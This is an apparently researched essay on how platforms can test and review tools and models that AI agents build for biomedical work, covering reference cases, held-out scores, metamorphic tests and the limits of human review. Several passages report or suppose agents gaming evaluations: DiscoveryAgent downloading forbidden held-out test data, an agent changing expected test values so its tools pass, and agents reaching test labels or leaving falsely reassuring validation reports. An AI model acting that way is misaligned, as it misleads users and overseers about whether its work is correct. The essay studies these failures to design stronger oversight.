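Whether a separate test writer would catch the sequence tool's error may depend on the tool's description. If the description says that positions count from 1 and intervals include both ends, the writer can work out that 101 to 110 is ten bases and write a length test, which the nine-letter answer fails. If it says only that the tool returns the sequence of an interval, the writer has to guess the convention and might guess the same way as the maker.

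The length test would also miss the version of the bug in which the agent adds 1 to the end position instead of subtracting 1 from the start. That version returns ten letters, shifted by one base. To catch it, the test-writer has to look up the correct letters, because it can't work out by reasoning which letters are at a given place in the human genome.

A second model can also work on the tests instead of the answers. Charoosaei and colleagues describe AdverTest, in which one agent writes tests while another plants bugs to get past them. The competition produces more sensitive tests, but it assumes that the original program is correct, so, like a mutation score, it can miss bugs that were already there.

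It also matters whether the second model is different from the first. ToolUniverse lets users choose among several language models for its agentic tools, including the tool that scores generated code. If the same model writes and scores the sequence tool, it may misread the coordinate rule both times. A different model may make the same mistake, since models are trained on much of the same text and off-by-one errors are common there. I still expect changing the model to help somewhat, but withholding the code probably helps more.

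### How many accepted tools are correct

The value of an acceptance test depends on the faulty tools that get through it and on how many faulty tools there were to begin with. Let c be the share of candidate tools that are correct, a the share of correct tools that pass, and m the share of faulty tools that pass. Then the share of accepted tools that are correct is

c × a / (c × a + (1 − c) × m).

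Suppose 700 of 1,000 candidate tools are correct and all 700 pass. If 60% of the 300 faulty tools also pass, the library admits 180 of them, and 700 of the 880 accepted tools (80%) are correct. If only 10% of the faulty tools pass, the library admits 30 of them, and 96% of the accepted tools are correct. The 70% share of correct candidates is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable figure for agent-created biomedical tools.

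| Share of faulty tools that pass | Faulty tools admitted, out of 300 | Accepted tools that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no test) | 300 | 70% |
| 86% | 258 | 73% |
| 75% | 225 | 76% |
| 60% | 180 | 80% |
| 30% | 90 | 89% |
| 10% | 30 | 96% |

The second and third rows correspond to the detection rates of 14% and 25% that Charoosaei and colleagues cite. If those rates carried over to tools, a test written from the faulty code would raise the share of correct tools only from 70% to 73%, though the tool's page might still report "all tests passed".

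The quality of the candidate tools matters as much as the test. With the 60% test, 94% of accepted tools are correct if 90% of the candidates were, but only 53% are correct if 40% of the candidates were. A test that seems adequate for simple database wrappers could therefore do badly on harder tools, such as statistical methods, even if it catches the same share of faults in both.

Repeated refinement lowers the share of accepted tools that are correct if the revisions don't fix the fault. Suppose a faulty tool has a 10% chance of passing each time, and each revision gives it a fresh chance. Then 19% of faulty tools pass at least once within two attempts, and 41% within five. The share of accepted tools that are correct falls from 96% after one attempt to 92% after two and 85% after five. Real revisions do fix some faults, so the true effect should be smaller, but a loop that stops at the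 first good score will still accept some faulty tools that passed by chance.

Rejecting correct tools hardly changes the share of accepted tools that are correct. If the 10% test also rejected a fifth of the correct tools, the library would admit 560 correct and 30 faulty ones, and 95% would be correct instead of 96%. But the test would keep out 140 correct tools, and agents may then break correct tools while trying to satisfy it.

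A second check helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose a tool must pass two checks, each of which misses 30% of faults. The first check lets through 90 of the 300 faulty tools. If the misses are independent, the second lets through 30% of those, which leaves 27, and 96% of the accepted tools are correct. If both checks miss the same faults, all 90 get through and 89% are correct, the same as with one check. If the second check misses 60% of the faults that got past the first, 54 get through and 93% are correct.

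Checks that share a source of error tend to miss the same faults. An agent's own test and a score from the same language model can both miss a coordinate fault because of the same misreading, so passing both may be little more evidence than passing one. Comparing the tool's output with the DNA letters in a genome browser would miss other faults, such as one that appears only on the opposite strand, but it would not miss the coordinate fault just because the agent had.

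## When can a tool or model be checked against known answers?

A platform can test a tool against a reference case, such as the DNA sequence shown in a genome browser, when someone other than the tool's maker has established the correct output for at least one input. Most database wrappers and much published software meet this condition, but trained models rarely do and need a different kind of check.

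### What makes a reference case independent

A reference case can expose one fault in a tool but miss another that it shares with the tool. Suppose the sequence tool takes its letters from the UCSC Genome Browser's database, and a reviewer compares its output with the letters on the browser's website. The comparison will expose the coordinate fault, because the browser's programmers wrote their own conversion between the two conventions. It can't expose an error in the stored sequence, because the tool and the website would both repeat it. A reviewer picking a reference case should therefore ask which mistakes it could share with the tool.

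The agent shouldn't see all the known answers used to check its tool, since it could fit its code to them. The maintainers of a shared library can withhold some reference cases and run them only after the agent has submitted the tool.

| Source of the answer | Suits | Mistakes it may share with the tool, or add |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Statistical methods and whole analyses | Rounding, unstated choices of data or method, errors in the paper |
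| Tutorial outputs | Wrappers around published software | Every fault in the original software |
| Authoritative databases | Lookups of sequences, genes and molecules | Errors in the database, and changes between versions |
| Expert-written tests | Tasks without a published example | The expert's own misreading of the task |

These sources only roughly match the classes ToolUniverse uses to review tools by origin, because a reference case tests the new code as well as the resource behind it.

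### One known sequence catches the nine-base tool

In nearly every human gene that makes a protein, the coding part begins with the letters ATG, the start codon. Suppose a gene annotation, which lists where genes lie on the genome, places one gene's start codon at positions 201 to 203, counting from 1 and including both ends. The reviewer enters 201 and 203, as the tool's description requires.

| Version of the tool | What the BED routine receives | Output |
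|---|---|---|
| Correct: subtracts 1 from the start | 200, 203 | ATG |
| Faulty: changes nothing | 201, 203 | TG |
| Faulty: adds 1 to the end | 201, 204 | TG and the next letter |

One case catches both faults, including the shift that a length test misses. It would probably also catch a tool that reads the wrong version of the genome, since three random letters match ATG only once in 64 tries, and ten letters would match by chance about once in a million. The reviewer should avoid a run of identical letters, though, because a shifted tool still returns the right answer in the middle of one.

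The reviewer can still spoil this test by copying the positions from a source that numbers them differently. The UCSC database tables, for example, would store the same start codon as 200, 203. If the reviewer enters those numbers, the faulty tool returns ATG and passes, while the correct tool returns four letters and fails. A submission form should therefore ask for the input, the expected output, the source and the source's numbering convention.

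### How close an answer has to be

DNA letters can be checked for an exact match, but numbers need a tolerance, which is the largest difference from the reference that still counts as a pass. The rounding of the reference value often sets the tolerance. The odds ratio of 1.53 that Gao and colleagues reported for the BCG vaccine trial could be a rounded form of anything from 1.525 to 1.535, so a tool that returns 1.531 agrees with it. The reference case should also specify which trial arm is the reference group. Switching the arms turns 1.53 into 0.65, and a tolerance wide enough to accept both would accept nearly any result.

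A tolerance can also hide the fault a test was supposed to find. Suppose a tool computes the share of G and C letters in an interval but drops the first base, like the faulty sequence tool. On an interval of 10,000 bases, the missing base changes the result by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the tool would pass with a tolerance of 0.1 points. On ten bases it can change the result by up to 10 points, so short intervals are better tests for this fault.

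Some tools use random numbers, so two correct runs can give different results. Suppose a tool estimates a p-value by shuffling the data 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled data show an effect at least as large as the original. If the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.002. A reviewer could accept any estimate within two standard errors, roughly 0.046 to 0.054. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes a run repeatable and helps detect later changes, but another program with the same seed will usually give a different answer.

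A check that accepts results within two standard errors of the known answer fails a correct tool about one time in twenty. With 20 such checks, a correct tool would fail at least one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Widening the range to three standard errors reduces that to about 5%, but makes smaller faults easier to miss.

### Paper2Agent and tutorial outputs

Published software often comes with tutorials that show both an input and its output. Paper2Agent, from Stanford University, uses them to test the tools it makes. Miao, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive and Reliable AI Agents*, describe how it turns a research paper and its public code into an MCP server in four stages:

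1. It identifies the paper's code and downloads it with any supporting files.
2. It sets up a software environment in which the code runs.
3. It writes tools from the code and assembles them into a server.
4. It tests and refines the tools, deploys the server and connects an agent to it.

In Paper2Agent, an orchestrator agent coordinates four sub-agents. The environment-manager installs the dependencies in an isolated workspace. The tutorial-scanner searches the code for genuine tutorials and selects the useful ones. Paper2Agent then runs those tutorials from start to finish on their example data and records the inputs, outputs and figures, which gives it known answers before it creates any tools. The tutorial-tool-extractor-implementor turns each reusable task into a function, replacing the tutorial's hard-coded values with inputs that a caller can set.

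The last sub-agent, the test-verifier-improver, writes tests using only the tutorial's examples. It runs them, diagnoses failures, applies fixes and tries again until the results match the tutorial's. If a function keeps failing, the agent removes the decorator that would have registered it on the server, so the tests serve as an acceptance test. Miao and colleagues do not report how many functions the agent removed.

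The expected answers come from the original software, so an agent that misunderstands the method will usually see a mismatch. However, the same sub-agent writes the tests and repairs the tools, so it could make a test pass by changing the expected value. Miao and colleagues describe no safeguard against that, and they give no numerical tolerance or rule for deciding when two figures match. A reviewer can at least inspect the test code, data, results and logs, which each generated project keeps, according to the guide that accompanies the code (Miao, Davis and colleagues, *Paper2Agent*, 2025).

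Miao and colleagues measured Paper2Agent's accuracy on AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how DNA variants affect gene regulation. Paper2Agent made 22 tools from AlphaGenome's code in about three hours on a laptop without human intervention. The researchers wrote 15 questions based on the AlphaGenome tutorial and another 15 with variants, alleles or tissues that appear in neither the paper nor its code. A typical question asked for the score of one variant in one cell type. The researchers manually ran the original AlphaGenome code to get the correct answers and manually graded the replies.

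| System, all using Claude Sonnet 4 | Tutorial questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the Paper2Agent tools | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Code with the AlphaGenome code | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Biomni | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The new questions are more valuable than the tutorial ones because a tool that had only stored the tutorial's answers would fail them. But both comparison systems did better on the new questions, so the new set was probably no harder. An agent with a true error rate of 10% would still get all 30 questions right about 4% of the time, so the perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. The score measures the agent and its tools together, and 30 questions can't test 22 tools thoroughly. Miao and colleagues did not run Paper2Agent without its testing stage, so the comparison can't show how many faults the tests caught.

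They checked two other sets of tools against analyses that people ran on the same data. For Scanpy, a package for analysing gene activity in single cells, they used three datasets from outside its code, and the agent's output matched the human analysts' results on all three. The analysts had followed Scanpy's official tutorials, so the match shows that the tools carry out the tutorials' procedure correctly on new data, but not whether that procedure suited the data.

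### ToolMaker and tests that the agent never saw

ToolMaker also writes tools from published code, but its developers tested it on cases withheld from the agent. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, give it a short task description, the address of a code repository and a list of inputs with one example value each, but no expected output for the example. ToolMaker installs the software, writes a function and runs it on the example. A language model then judges whether the result is plausible and whether the logs contain signs of an error. If the model finds a problem, ToolMaker diagnoses it and rewrites the function.

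Wölflein and colleagues built a benchmark, TM-Bench, to measure how many of the finished tools were correct. It has 15 tasks, mostly medical, with 42 test calls and 124 unit tests, each a small automated check of one property. The test calls use different values and datasets from the example. The unit tests cover the structure of the output, its values, any files the tool creates and whether it crashes. Some value tests compare accuracy, while others check only whether numbers fall in a plausible range or have the expected statistical properties.

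The researchers curated the tasks and thank three other people for contributing some. One of them, Junhao Liang, is the first author of the liver cancer study behind a task about verifying biomarkers. The researchers don't credit anyone by name for individual tests, but presumably the people who prepared the tasks wrote most of them. The researchers included only software that they had managed to install themselves, so more failures are likely in a registry that accepts submissions from anyone.

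In the February 2025 results, ToolMaker built 12 of 15 tools correctly, meaning that each passed every unit test. OpenHands, a general coding agent given nearly the same instructions, built 3. Both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With o3-mini, another model of the time, ToolMaker built 9 correctly. Today's agents would probably do better.

In the published algorithm, ToolMaker's loop ends only when the language model judges that the tool has worked. The three incorrect tools had therefore presumably passed a plausibility check before the held-out tests caught them. The unit-test pass rate partly hides these failures, because the tools passed 116 of the 124 tests (94%). The biomarker tool passed 4 of its 6 tests although neither of its two test calls fully succeeded. A registry that reports the share of tests passed would make such a tool look mostly right.

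### Inputs that the examples leave out

Another of the three failures came from an input unlike the example. The tool predicts from a protein's sequence which of its parts lie close together. It worked on two test calls but failed on a sequence that contained a mask, a marker for an unknown part. When Wölflein and colleagues put a mask in the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. However, a registry that reveals a failing input in this way can no longer use it as a hidden test and needs a new case to replace it.

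Tutorials have the same weakness because they use typical inputs. If a fault affects a share f of inputs, then n randomly chosen cases catch it with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. One case is enough to catch the coordinate fault, which affects almost every interval. For a fault that affects 1% of inputs, ten cases have only about a 10% chance of catching it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 300. Choosing unusual inputs takes less work than collecting hundreds of ordinary ones. For the sequence tool, these might include an interval of one base, the last base of a chromosome and a position beyond the end, which should produce an error message.

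Acceptance tests should also cover missing inputs. Miao and colleagues list the inputs for an AlphaGenome tool that plots a variant's predicted effects. The variant has default values: chromosome 22, position 36201698, A changed to C. If a calling agent leaves out the position, the tool may well draw a convincing figure for a variant the user didn't ask about. A test that reproduces the tutorial would not catch this, because it would pass even if it supplied no variant. A registry can require that inputs identifying the patient, gene, molecule or variant have no defaults, and check this by calling the tool without them.

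### When the reference is wrong

A tool that faithfully copies a faulty program will match the results in that program's tutorial. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that Paper2Agent can't reliably turn code with unresolved errors into a working tool. An unnoticed error is worse, because the tests would then push the agent to reproduce it.

Test questions can also be wrong. Two of the sample questions from Miao and colleagues contain the same cell type code, CL:0000100, but one calls the cells motor neurons and the other calls them neuronal stem cells, so at least one label is wrong. A tool that uses the code and one that uses the name could return different numbers, and only one would match the answer key. This may not have affected any grades, but it shows how easily an error can get into a small, hand-made test set.

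Published conclusions are poorer references than published numbers. The AlphaGenome paper examined a variant associated with LDL cholesterol and emphasised two nearby genes, *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*. The agent using the Paper2Agent tools named a third, *SORT1*, as the most likely cause. It cited the high score for the variant's predicted effect on *SORT1* (0.99982) and the gene's known role in LDL secretion. The other two genes had slightly higher scores (0.99998 each). In a separate database of human liver tissue, the variant was associated with the activity of all three genes.

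Miao and colleagues value this as a way to reassess published conclusions, but note that it is hard to assign a cause when one variant affects several genes. An acceptance test shouldn't treat either answer as correct. It can check the three scores, which the original code will reproduce, and leave out the choice of gene.

When a tool and its reference disagree, it makes sense to consult another source before changing either. A registry can help by letting submitters contest a reference case with evidence. It should record any correction, because tools that passed under the old answer may need to be retested.

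### Checking relations when no answer is available

When nobody knows the correct output for any convenient input, a tester can use a metamorphic test, which runs the tool on several related inputs and checks a relation that must hold between the outputs. For example, the letters the sequence tool returns for positions 101 to 110 must equal those for 101 to 105 followed by those for 106 to 110.

| Version of the tool | One call, 101 to 110 | Two calls, 101 to 105 and 106 to 110 | Result |
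|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | bases 101 to 110 | bases 101 to 110 | Pass |
| Nine-base fault | bases 102 to 110 | bases 102 to 105, then 107 to 110 | Fail |
| Shifted by one | bases 102 to 111 | bases 102 to 111 | Pass |

A metamorphic test can compare a sequence fetched in one call with the same sequence fetched in two calls and joined. A tool that drops the first letter of every call fails, because one call loses one letter and two calls lose two. A tool that shifts every position by the same amount passes, as does one that reads the wrong version of the genome. Metamorphic tests are good at finding inconsistencies but poor at finding errors that affect every output alike, so they can't replace a check against a known sequence where one is available.

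The relation needs an independent source, just as an answer does. An agent that assumes the BED convention would join 101 to 105 with 105 to 110, because adjacent BED intervals share an endpoint. The nine-base tool satisfies this incorrect relation. A reviewer can derive the correct one from the tool's description without reading the code.

### Trained models need a score on unseen data

Even a well-trained model that predicts liver injury from a molecule's structure will be wrong about some molecules, so a single right or wrong prediction is weak evidence of whether it works. The platform has to score the model on many molecules whose outcomes are known. That score is only informative if the agent that built the model never saw the test data and couldn't edit the scoring script.

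Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set up such an evaluation in *DRUGSAGE* for agents that build models for drug discovery. Their own agent, DrugSAGE, finds methods in the literature, tries out candidate models and reuses what worked on earlier prediction tasks. They tested it and its competitors on 33 tasks, such as predicting solubility, toxicity and the inhibition of particular enzymes.

Each task has a pool of molecules for training and validation and a separate test set. A fixed script, prepare.py, loads the data, divides the pool, calculates the score and saves the predictions. The agents write their models in a different file, and their instructions forbid them to change prepare.py or use the test labels, which are the measured outcomes for the test molecules. Each candidate model is trained five times with different random seeds, and the agent picks the one with the best validation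 score. The reported result is that candidate's average score on the test set.

Choosing by validation score matters because the agents could try 20 candidates per task. If all 20 were equally good and their test scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best score would be about 0.019 too high. The error would usually be smaller in practice because real candidates resemble one another, but an agent that selects on the test set will still tend to overstate its model's performance.

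The lock on the DrugSAGE evaluation is mostly an instruction. In the interface that Zhang and colleagues show for one competing agent, the loading function hands the agent's own script the test table along with the training data, and the scoring function runs inside that script. The rule against using test labels suggests that an agent could reach them. Zhang and colleagues describe no technical barrier, although they also report no sign that any agent broke the rule. This may be acceptable in a research comparison where people can read the code afterwards. A registry that receives models from strangers should enforce the rule technically:

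- The submitter provides the trained model and code that accepts inputs and returns predictions.
- The registry runs that code on its own machine, without network access, and supplies the test molecules without their labels.
- The registry's script compares the predictions with the labels, which never leave its control.
- The registry limits how often a submitter can try, because an agent that sees its score after each attempt can select on the test set anyway.

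The registry also has to calculate every score itself. In the DrugSAGE comparison, the scores for Biomni came from the Biomni team, and Zhang and colleagues state that they did not reproduce them. A library's users would have no way to weigh such scores against the others.

Guaranteeing that the agent never saw the test data is harder than locking a script. Of the 33 tasks, 22 come from Therapeutics Data Commons, a collection with a public leaderboard, and DrugSAGE searches public code for methods. Some of its best solutions also include pretrained models, which may have learned from molecules in the test set. Zhang and colleagues did guard against one leak by building DrugSAGE's memory from 16 smaller tasks and testing how well it transferred to the other 17, 11 of which came from a different collection. The safest test data for a registry would be unpublished measurements, but these are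 expensive and will exist for only a few properties. Where the registry has to use public data, its maintainers should note this next to the score and remove test molecules that are nearly identical to training ones.

If the submitter claims a score, the registry can check it by training the model again. On the solubility task, a solution that DrugSAGE had carried over from an earlier task had an average error of 0.686, with a standard deviation of 0.006 over five runs. If the registry repeated the five runs and found the same spread, the two averages should differ by more than about 0.009 only 5% of the time, so a larger gap would need an explanation. That spread doesn't include variation from the choice of test molecules, and a different test set could change the error much more.

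The registry should publish the score in units that a caller can use. Zhang and colleagues summarise DrugSAGE's performance on the 17 tasks as 0.935, on a scale from the worst system in the comparison to the best. That scale is fair for ranking agents, but a chemist deciding whether to trust a solubility prediction needs to know the typical error.

DrugSAGE also has a library of "skills", instructions and code for using published methods. A skill enters the library only if its syntax and dependencies pass checks, the calls in a short example match the installed software, and the example runs. These checks show that a skill runs, but the separate evaluation is still needed to measure the accuracy of a model built with it. A registry that labels both kinds of entry "validated" would mislead its users.

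### Which inputs the model is valid for

A good score applies only to inputs like those in the test set. Two of the DrugSAGE tasks involve predicting how quickly liver preparations break down a molecule, one for human liver and the other for rat liver. Models for both tasks take a molecule and return a number, so their schemas could be identical, and an agent with a question about patients could call the rat model without triggering an error. The submission should therefore specify the species, laboratory test and kinds of molecule that the training data covers.

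This statement matters more when datasets are small. The liver injury task in the DrugSAGE experiments has 475 molecules across its training and test sets, and a task on protein binding in rat blood has 135. A model trained on so few examples will still return a reliable-looking number for a molecule unlike any of them.

A registry can test a model's declared range by submitting a molecule outside it and checking that the tool returns a warning. It can also score the model separately on test molecules that resemble the training set and on those that don't. If the error is much larger for the unfamiliar molecules, the submitter should narrow the declared range. The registry can also run a metamorphic test by submitting the same molecule in several of the spellings that the SMILES text format allows. If the predicted liver injury risk changes with the spelling, the model has a fault, whatever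 the true risk is.

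## What does human review add, and can it keep up?

Checks against known answers miss some faults, such as a statistical method that doesn't suit the tool's stated use or code that also copies its inputs to an outside server. A human reviewer can catch both, but only with the right material and background and enough time.

### What a reviewer looks at

| Material | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can hide | Expertise |
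|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Wrong conversions, hidden data transfers, undisclosed filters | Later changes to a remote database or server | Programming, plus the field's conventions |
| Sample inputs and outputs | Wrong length, unit or size of answer | Faults on other inputs, hidden data transfers | A sense of what the right answer looks like |
| Scientific claim in the description | An unsuitable method, population or reference genome | Code that doesn't follow the description | Research experience in the field |
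| Record of how the agent made the tool | Use of test data, discarded results | Anything the record omits | Experience of building similar tools |

A reviewer who reads only the description of the nine-base sequence tool will not find its fault. A programmer who reads the code will see two positions passed unchanged to a routine, but will recognise the fault only if they know that the routine takes BED coordinates. A biologist who has never programmed can find it in a sample of the output by counting nine letters for an interval of ten.

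By contrast, only someone who knows clinical trials is likely to question the participant filter in the tool that compares the severity of adverse events between trial arms. The tool's sample output, an odds ratio of 1.53, looks ordinary, and a programmer will probably assume, correctly, that the filter is deliberate. A platform that assigns one reviewer to each tool will therefore miss some kinds of fault unless that reviewer knows both the code and the science.

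People also tend to check what they already understand. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an earlier study by Gu and colleagues in which 22 analysts checked AI-written data analyses. They could consult the code, plain-language explanations, charts and the data. Those comfortable with code read it, while others relied on the explanations or went back to the original data. Scientific peer reviewers may rarely look at the code at all. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One said of a fault found by an AI system that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out".

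The most revealing evidence about a trained model can be the record of how the agent built it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent that saves every query, code version and result. Scientists can ask about this record through an audit agent, a separate language model agent that can access everything saved. In one run, DiscoveryAgent built a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. An audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data, despite instructions not to. The researchers returned to a version saved before the download, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. The finished model's test score would not have revealed the problem, because leaked test data makes the score look better.

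### How many errors people find

Queen and colleagues also tested how well people find errors in an agent's work. They produced a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's runs and altered it so that some statements misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight people had an hour each to look for errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved record and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
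|---|---|---|
| Reported findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

An average of 0.25 means that one of the four people without the audit agent found one planted error and the other three found none. Some of their other 20 findings may have been real faults that nobody had planted. The groups were very small, the researchers were testing their own system, and code from a long research project is much harder to check than a 40-line wrapper. But a reviewer checking a tool against its description also has to compare statements with code, and people who had the code and an hour to check it mostly failed at this.

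Reviewers may also approve code without finding anything. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four short pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. Some engineers left no comment even on these, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

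The experiment tested whether information about the author changes how reviewers rate identical code. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on the ratings, in a group where 98% used AI to write code themselves. A senior job title raised the ratings by about 0.15 on a standardised scale, which gives a registry a reason to hide the submitter's name until the reviewer has judged the tool. The study measured ratings, not bugs found, so it can't show whether reviewers read AI-assisted code less carefully.

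### Automation bias

An agent-created tool usually reaches its reviewer with passing tests or a high score attached. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into commission errors, where people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, where they overlook something because the system didn't flag it. A reviewer who reads "all tests passed" before opening the code risks an omission error.

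The clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

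Those percentages are not reliable estimates for tool review, because the system was simulated, it was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and a rating on a mammogram is harder to verify than a count of DNA letters. Tools within a library also differ in how hard they are to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to check. Reviewers may therefore defer most on statistical methods and trained models, where callers are also least likely to notice a mistake.

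Asking the agent to explain its code may not help. Bansal and colleagues, cited in the study of spatial biologists, found that explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct. A more promising approach is to have reviewers write down the output they expect for a sample input before they see the tool's output or test results. This idea is inferred from how the bias toward accepting AI output works, and a platform would still need to test it.

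### How many reviewers 100 tools a week need

If agents submit 100 candidate tools a week and each takes 45 minutes to review, the reviews take 75 hours, which is full-time work for two people. If a person can review code attentively for only four hours a day, the platform needs almost four reviewers. If each tool also needs 45 minutes from a scientist in the relevant field, the total rises to between seven and eight people.

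One hundred tools a week is about twice ToolUniverse's growth between autumn 2025 and July 2026, which was roughly 50 a week. Agents could easily produce 100 a week. mims-harvard's *Automated Life Science API Discovery & Tool Creation*, a skill from the GitHub account of ToolUniverse's developers, gives agents instructions for finding web services and turning them into tools. It allows 30 to 60 minutes to write the tools for one service and 10 to 20 minutes to validate each tool. If every service yields five tools, an agent needs about 40 hours to write and validate 100 of them, and several agents can work at once.

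*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar situation at a software company, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The number per developer did double, but not until the tenth month. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

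| Measure | Before the target | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

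The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Nearly all the extra reviewing therefore consisted of approvals that left no record of what the reviewer had checked.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that the measures miss many defects. The measures would be even weaker for scientific tools, because developers only undo a change after somebody notices a fault. He and colleagues conclude that human attention becomes the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. They studied one company with generous AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

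Open-source projects often skip human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had visible human involvement. Developers' stated standards are higher. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes than from human-written ones when in doubt.

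Missed reviews may have more to do with people who submit a great deal of AI-written code than with AI-written code itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of AI developers, where about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a human review. The rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Tool libraries that accept batches from automated pipelines are likely to have submitters like these.

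### Approval points in an automated pipeline

One response is to let the agent do most of the work but make it stop at set points for a person's approval. The mims-harvard skill has three. A person approves the subject areas after the agent looks for gaps in ToolUniverse, reviews the tools after the agent writes them, and does a final review before the agent submits the pull request. The maintainers then do their own review.

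Approving the subject areas takes the least review time of the three, since it can stop the agent from writing tools that nobody needs. The review of the written tools is also well timed, because it comes before the skill's validation phase and the reviewer can judge the code without seeing passing tests. Queen and colleagues found some benefit from human decisions partway through a project. A scientist steered one run of DiscoveryAgent by choosing what it should investigate next, and the resulting model beat the one from an unsteered run on 134 of 217 sets of protein measurements. That is a single comparison, and the average gain was small.

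The final review is more exposed to automation bias. The skill's template for the validation report already contains ticked boxes, "None - all tests passing!" under the heading for issues, and a conclusion that all tools are ready for integration. A careless agent could leave much of this unchanged. Even an accurate report would cover only loading, schemas and test identifiers, so every box could be ticked for the nine-base tool. The reviewer may also have started the pipeline, and may want the tools it produced.

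### A language model as first reviewer

A language model can read every submission within minutes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many real bugs such reviewers find in 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed, but the review agents weren't told that there was a bug.

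The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. It also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the original reviewers let the change through, which is the most useful result for an acceptance test. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes, so reviewing 100 tools would cost roughly $300.

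Yang and colleagues also state that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs, but this figure results from the benchmark's design, which drew about half the bugs from human reviewers' comments and half from later fixes. The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms, which a platform's reviewers would have to investigate. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models over-criticised correct code, and more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

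Suppose 30 of the 100 candidate tools are faulty. A model reviewer flags 70% of the faulty tools and wrongly flags 20% of the correct ones, and people review only what it flags. They check 35 tools, 21 of them faulty, in about 26 hours instead of 75. The other 65 enter the library without human review, including nine faulty ones, or 30% of all the faulty tools. The human reviewers may also miss some of the 21 faulty tools they check.

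Some of these misses will happen because the reviewing model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the tool. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models that converted Python 2 code to Python 3 and then reviewed their own work. Conversion can change what the code does, since 7 / 2 gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3. Self-review caught about 68% of these changes, but one model approved all of its own errors. Several models correctly explained the difference between the versions and then said that the converted code behaved the same.

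Adding a review by a different model may catch more errors than having the same model review twice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus in a fresh session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model tested, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than Opus. Song worked alone and had to exclude some baseline records of uncertain origin, so these results need replication.

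Changing the model also does little when all the models lack the same knowledge. In small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in page numbering, in every run. For bugs that broke a convention of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. The nine-base fault has features of both, since it is an off-by-one error that depends on the outside routine's convention. Yang and colleagues report that review agents misjudge how external libraries behave and trust descriptions and code comments too much. A platform can reduce the problem by giving the reviewing model the routine's documentation.

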